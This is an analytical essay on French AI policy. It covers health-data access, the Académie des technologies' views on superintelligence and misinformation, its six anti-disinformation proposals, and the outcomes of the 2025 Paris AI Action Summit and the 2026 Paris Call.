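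Access to health data was a more stubborn problem. In 2019 France created a national platform, the Health Data Hub, to simplify researchers' access to medical records. Its choice of an American company's cloud caused a dispute over sovereignty, and in January 2022 the state stopped seeking the CNIL's permission to copy the main databases onto it. Researchers still needed case-by-case authorisation, which could take more than six months. Much of this delay came from procedures that France had kept although the GDPR did not require them. To reduce it, the AI Commission asked for fewer prior authorisations and faster answers from the CNIL. This request was narrower than the academy's and easier to reconcile with European law.

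Villani's report proposed that companies pool their data, that the state open some privately held data case by case, and that citizens be able to move their own data from one service to another. The academy wanted to make it easier for companies to use the data they already had. Villani's proposals would also have helped companies that had little data, and helping them matters more if the aim is to challenge established American firms.

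### Would one company supply AI as a service?

The Académie des technologies saw the difficulty of using AI as a reason for hope. It reasoned that because success depended on knowledge of each trade, AI would not be a "service" supplied by one dominant company, for example an American one. It thought many centres of excellence in different fields were a more realistic prospect than a few giants selling to the whole world.

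At the end of 2026, no single company dominates general-purpose models, but the strongest ones that the public can use come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most customers rent them as a service. Chinese developers lead among models whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of these about three months behind the leading closed models. The academy correctly doubted that there would be a monopoly, but the fragmentation it expected has not happened, at least for the underlying models. Training them takes so much computing power that few companies can compete, and one model can serve many trades.

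The academy's reasoning holds better for companies that use AI models. A bank or a car-parts maker that rents a model must still connect it to its own records, test it on its own cases and train its staff. Under its strategy, the government wants 40 percent of companies with more than ten employees to use off-the-shelf AI by 2030, and 20 percent to use AI adapted to their needs. The first target is mainly about competitiveness, while the second is closer to the mastery that the academy had in mind.

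Mistral AI is France's main answer to dependence on foreign AI models. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the company had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. French companies and ministries can run such a model on their own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. This increases French sovereignty even if the model is not the best available, but the gain is incomplete because Mistral depends on chips from the American company Nvidia and many of its investors are foreign. The Cour des comptes ranked France first in Europe for generative AI, in a comparison that expressly excluded the United States and China.

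### Jobs in companies that adopted AI

The academy set employment aside in 2018 as a question that also needed economists and sociologists. The AI Commission, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion, reported that French companies that had adopted AI went on to employ more people than comparable companies that had not.

The finding comes from research by Aghion and his colleagues. They combined official surveys, in which companies say whether they use AI, with records of employment and sales, for adoption around 2018 to 2020. They then compared changes over time in adopters and non-adopters, which removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as the adopters' larger size at the start. Employment and sales both rose after adoption. AI probably made these companies more productive, so they sold more and needed more staff, and the jobs this added outnumbered those AI replaced. *How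 Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel, Jaravel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the effect varied with the use, and that some uses were associated with a fall in employment.

The method cannot rule out that companies adopted AI because they already expected to grow. Growth among adopters also does not mean that the country has more jobs, since they may have taken customers from competitors that then cut staff. The data predate ChatGPT and the systems that now write software or handle correspondence with little supervision. The study is good evidence that adopting AI does not always lead a company to shrink, but much weaker evidence about employment in 2026.

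## Which risks count: superintelligence, misinformation and the Paris summit

In 2018 the Académie des technologies listed the four debates about AI that it considered most important. The list included employment but not superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In 2024 the Académie devoted a whole report to misinformation. The French government chose similar priorities at the Paris summit, which critics accused of neglecting the gravest dangers.

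### Why the academy set superintelligence aside

The academy had heard two opponents of AI, Cédric Sauviat and Marie David of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), which wanted to apply the precautionary principle to AI if the risk looked too great. The academy agreed that AI raised serious questions, above all about control, but it did not accept the case for precaution. It argued that superintelligence was the only risk grave enough to justify precaution, and that this risk was very hard to assess and remained "completely theoretical". It therefore held that the debates that mattered were about the present and the near future. It also left superintelligence aside for a practical reason, since the subject would need another report of the same length. It referred readers instead to *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, and none of its main papers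 on AI since then has covered the subject at that length.

The plausibility of superintelligence is hard to assess, but that doesn't make the risk small. The academy followed Tegmark in holding that nobody could say whether general AI would arrive, and it criticised experts who declared it impossible. It advised companies to weigh probability against impact, and to keep unlikely developments with large effects in their strategy. It was thinking of the effect of a new competitor, and never applied the method to the outcome it thought most serious. Expected harm can't be calculated without a usable probability, and any imagined catastrophe could demand attention if it were big enough. These are good reasons to spend modestly on research and monitoring, but poor reasons to leave the subject out.

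The claim that only superintelligence is grave enough is weaker. A system no cleverer than its users could still help a small group make a pathogen or disable a power grid, and the academy did not discuss such cases. It also seems to have understood precaution as a reason to stop, but precaution can mean much less than a ban. The precautionary principle in French constitutional law, which covers the environment and not AI, requires authorities to assess uncertain risks of serious and irreversible damage and to take provisional, proportionate measures.

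"Completely theoretical" was a reasonable description in 2018, when each AI system did one narrow job. But it doesn't settle the matter, because precaution is meant for harm that nobody has yet observed. The academy's sense of what was remote also proved unreliable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had given 2030 as the date when chatbots could pass as human in the Turing test, and in 2018 the academy described that date as far off. Six years later *IA générative & mésinformation*, the academy's report on misinformation by Curien, Biernat and colleagues, listed language generation among the fields where AI had already passed that test.

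### The four nearer questions

The academy ranked its four debates by how plausible each risk was, starting with fairness. A program that learns from past decisions takes on the biases in its data and in its designer's choices. The academy warned that such programs easily produce conservative rules, which suit most people at the expense of minorities and the socially vulnerable.

The next question was whether people will accept a machine's decision at all, even a fair one. The AFCIA feared that technical possibility and profit would settle this before any public debate. The academy replied that democracies have the means to decide, provided the systems are transparent and the authorities prepare the debate properly. It conceded that this would not satisfy people who reject the very aim of AI.

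The third risk was to jobs, and the last was control, meaning whether people can know what an algorithm is doing and whether it does what its makers announced. The academy had online recommendations and self-driving cars in mind, but said the same question would carry a "strong" risk with a general AI, a subject it had earlier excluded. Its remedy was again certification, developed alongside the technology. This works when early failures are small enough to learn from, but people worried about superintelligence doubt that they would be.

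### The AI Commission and the counter-report

The Artificial Intelligence Commission took a similar position in 2024. It warned against excessive pessimism and optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. None of its main recommendations would limit how capable AI systems may become. It did propose a world AI organisation to evaluate and oversee these systems, and that organisation could in principle look for catastrophic dangers. Yann LeCun, a member of the Commission, had for years publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

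A counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"), appeared the same year. Its title parodied the Commission's *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("our ambition for France"). The Commission had finished its work, and no reply from it is known. The parody points to a real difficulty, because the Commission included the heads of companies that build AI or depend on it. They knew the technology well but had a commercial interest in treating its dangers as manageable. A body asked mainly how France can succeed in AI is also unlikely to spend long on whether some systems should not exist.

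### From chatbots to false information

The academy's April 2023 opinion on language models responded to the public excitement over ChatGPT. It covered technical, operational and industrial aspects, and Curien and colleagues later noted that it barely touched on the quality of public information. The opinion did reach some officials. In *Matrice « AFOM » d'une IA générative de texte* (2024), Cedip, a training centre for the ecology and housing ministries, rearranged the academy's remarks into a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

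To fill the gap, a working group of about thirty people met monthly from July 2023 to September 2024 and heard some fifteen experts. Its report sorts bad information into categories that fit inside one another like Russian dolls, an image that the Académie des technologies (2024) also used for a public session on the subject. Suppose a town has tested its drinking water twenty times:

- **Malinformation** is incomplete or partisan, though not necessarily false. A post mentions only the one bad result.
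- **Misinformation** is false, whatever the intent. A resident misreads that result and writes that the water is poisonous.
- **Disinformation** is false on purpose. Someone invents a result to frighten voters.
- **A deep fake** is disinformation made with AI, such as a fabricated video of the mayor confirming the invented result.

Other writers often use "malinformation" for true information that someone spreads to cause harm, so the academy uses the term more broadly than usual.

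According to the report, language models produce falsehoods because of how they learn. A model learns to predict how a text continues. After "the cat ate", it gives a high probability to "the mouse", adds the words and predicts again. As the story goes on, the training data contains fewer similar passages and the probabilities become less meaningful, but the model still produces a continuation. Its developers then train it to answer questions and to refuse some of them, but the aim is still to produce plausible text rather than true text. The same thing can happen with pictures. In one of the report's examples, a system captioned a photograph of a tropical market as customers crowding round the fruit stalls, when the people in it were the sellers.

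This account fits a model that answers from memory better than one that looks up documents first, a technique the report also describes. The academy's summary uses the wrong word when it calls generative AI a potential pocket of *disinformation* whatever its makers' intentions. By the academy's own definitions, an unintended falsehood is misinformation.

The training data also give each model what the academy calls an implicit editorial line, unlike a newspaper's, which readers usually know. For example, a model might complete "Kevin came out of" with "prison", but use "the house" for "Jean-Benoît", a more bourgeois name.

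The academy was more cautious about the effects. It found that researchers disagreed about how alarming the problem was but agreed on two points: little is known about whether exposure to disinformation changes people's attitudes, and online falsehoods are part of a wider system that includes traditional media and politicians. The direction of causation is also unclear. Research at Sciences Po's Médialab suggests that many of the heaviest spreaders and readers of false news were already hostile to elites and institutions, so they may look for stories that fit their views. Generative AI might still make the problem worse by giving these people more convincing fakes, but the academy thought it was too early to know.

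The academy also wrote that a massive invasion of falsehood had not been established, but it still made six proposals. In 2018, it had left superintelligence out because of uncertainty. The cases differ, since investigators can already examine false videos and the accounts that share them. But if the academy could act on a poorly understood risk in 2024, uncertainty alone was not enough reason to do nothing about superintelligence in 2018.

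### Six proposals

1. **ChatPedia.** Teachers and pupils would use and improve a shared generative AI tool within the state school system.
2. **A statistical base.** The statistics office, Insee, and the computing institute Inria could track online activity alongside offline behaviour, so that researchers can test whether one causes the other.
3. **An advisory committee on scientific and technical information.** It would work under Arcom, the broadcasting and online regulator, and call on experts from the national academies to improve media coverage.
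4. **An observatory of artificial publishing.** It would regularly test popular language models and publish their implicit editorial lines.
5. **An artificiality score.** Large platforms would have to display it on their most viral content.
6. **Wider penalties.** The defence code would punish any disinformation operation that benefits a foreign power, instead of only particular acts such as giving false information to the French authorities.

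The academy stressed that none of this required creating a new administrative body. The statistical base is the most useful of the six, because it would help show whether the others are worth having. The advisory committee would give the academy a role, and the committee's value would depend on whether journalists asked for help before publishing.

### Scoring one viral video

Suppose that two days before an election, a video seems to show a mayor admitting that she sold public land to a friend. Under the fifth proposal, the platform would show two probabilities, perhaps 85 percent that AI generated the video and 20 percent that automated accounts spread it on a large scale. Viewers would learn that the video is probably synthetic and that real people are probably sharing it.

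Both figures could be wrong. The detector might mistake heavy compression or an AI noise filter for signs of fabrication, or miss the output of a new generator. If the pictures are real and only the voice is cloned, a single probability for the whole video is hard to interpret. As for the other figure, a paid team of humans could escape detection, while enthusiastic supporters who all post at once could look like robots.

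The probability also depends on how common fakes are. A detector might catch 90 percent of synthetic videos and wrongly flag 5 percent of real ones. If 100 out of 1,000 viral videos are synthetic, it would flag 90 of them and 45 real ones, so a flagged video would have a two-in-three chance of being synthetic. If only 20 are synthetic, it would flag 18 of them and 49 real ones, and the chance would fall to about 27 percent. A platform that ignored this would display a probability that looks more precise than it is.

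The report defines the score only by how someone made the content and how it spread, so even a perfect score would not tell viewers whether the mayor sold the land. A genuine clip from a play in which she acted could deceive everyone and score close to zero on both, while an accurate animation from a health agency could score high. The Académie des technologies blurred this point in its press release *Lutte contre la mésinformation à l'ère de l'IA* (2025), where it promised that the score would inform people about the content's origin and *véracité*, or truthfulness.

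The AI Act deals with synthetic content at an earlier stage. Makers of generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose it, with lighter duties for satire and art. The Act defines a deep fake by whether it would falsely appear authentic, so no proof of intent to deceive is needed. These duties apply from August 2026, with extra time for generators already on sale. A mark added at the source is more reliable than a guess made afterwards, but a forger can remove it or choose a tool that never adds one. The academy's score is meant for those cases. Its measure of automated spreading has no equivalent in the AI Act, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk of disinformation.

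No authority is known to have adopted any of the six proposals as the academy wrote them. The AI Act requires labels on synthetic content, but the EU had settled the Act before the academy reported. On foreign interference, which the sixth proposal addressed, a later information report from the Assemblée nationale judged that France had strengthened its operational means but that they still seemed insufficient, and it proposed eighteen measures of its own.

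### What the academy and parliament wanted before the summit

The academy's press release of 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, mentioned the summit in its first sentence. But the academy's requests were mostly for French ministries, regulators and platforms, and left little for heads of state to negotiate. Its public webinar was on 14 February, after the delegations had left. In the release, the academy also narrowed its sixth proposal to operations that foreign powers orchestrate against the nation's fundamental interests. That version would be easier to defend on free speech grounds, but violations would be harder to prove in court.

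The parliamentary office OPECST addressed the summit more directly. Its three rapporteurs, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, examined about ten schemes for the world governance of AI and made eighteen recommendations, five of them for France to support in Paris. They wanted the summit to drop an approach focused exclusively on risk, and they wanted a single international organisation under the United Nations to take charge of governance. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, they told colleagues when presenting the work that AI inspired hopes that were sometimes excessive and fears that were not always justified. The academy had taken much the same view in 2018, but in 2025 it wanted tools against one particular harm, while OPECST wanted to change how governments discussed AI.

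### The declaration and the refusals

The Paris meeting followed summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, which focused on safety. At Bletchley, governments including the United States and China recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

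France changed the emphasis, starting with the name, which was now the "Action" summit. About sixty countries and international organisations, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They called for wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, attention to jobs and energy use, and AI that is safe and trustworthy. They praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but added no thresholds or way to check compliance. They also promised to keep working on the risks to "information integrity", the closest the declaration came to the academy's subject.

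The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

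Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. So did Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had led the international scientific report on AI safety prepared for it. Their main objection was that governments were losing time to address dangers that could arrive within a few years, not that jobs, energy and access were unimportant.

Before the summit, the organisers told a hearing in the Assemblée nationale that they wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The plans also included a foundation for AI in the public interest. The organisers could add that trust in AI was one of the summit's themes and that France had just set up INESIA to evaluate models. At a later hearing, deputies heard that France had rallied others to its own vision. The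 number of signatures supports this as a diplomatic claim but doesn't refute Bengio's complaint, since many governments could sign precisely because the text required so little of them on safety.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, twenty-one months after the Paris summit, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing of AI systems and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

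These commitments are closer to what the critics had wanted in 2025, but far fewer governments made them. The signatories promised testing only "where appropriate", which leaves a company room to decide against it. They set no deadlines and agreed on no common limit beyond which a system would be too dangerous to release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
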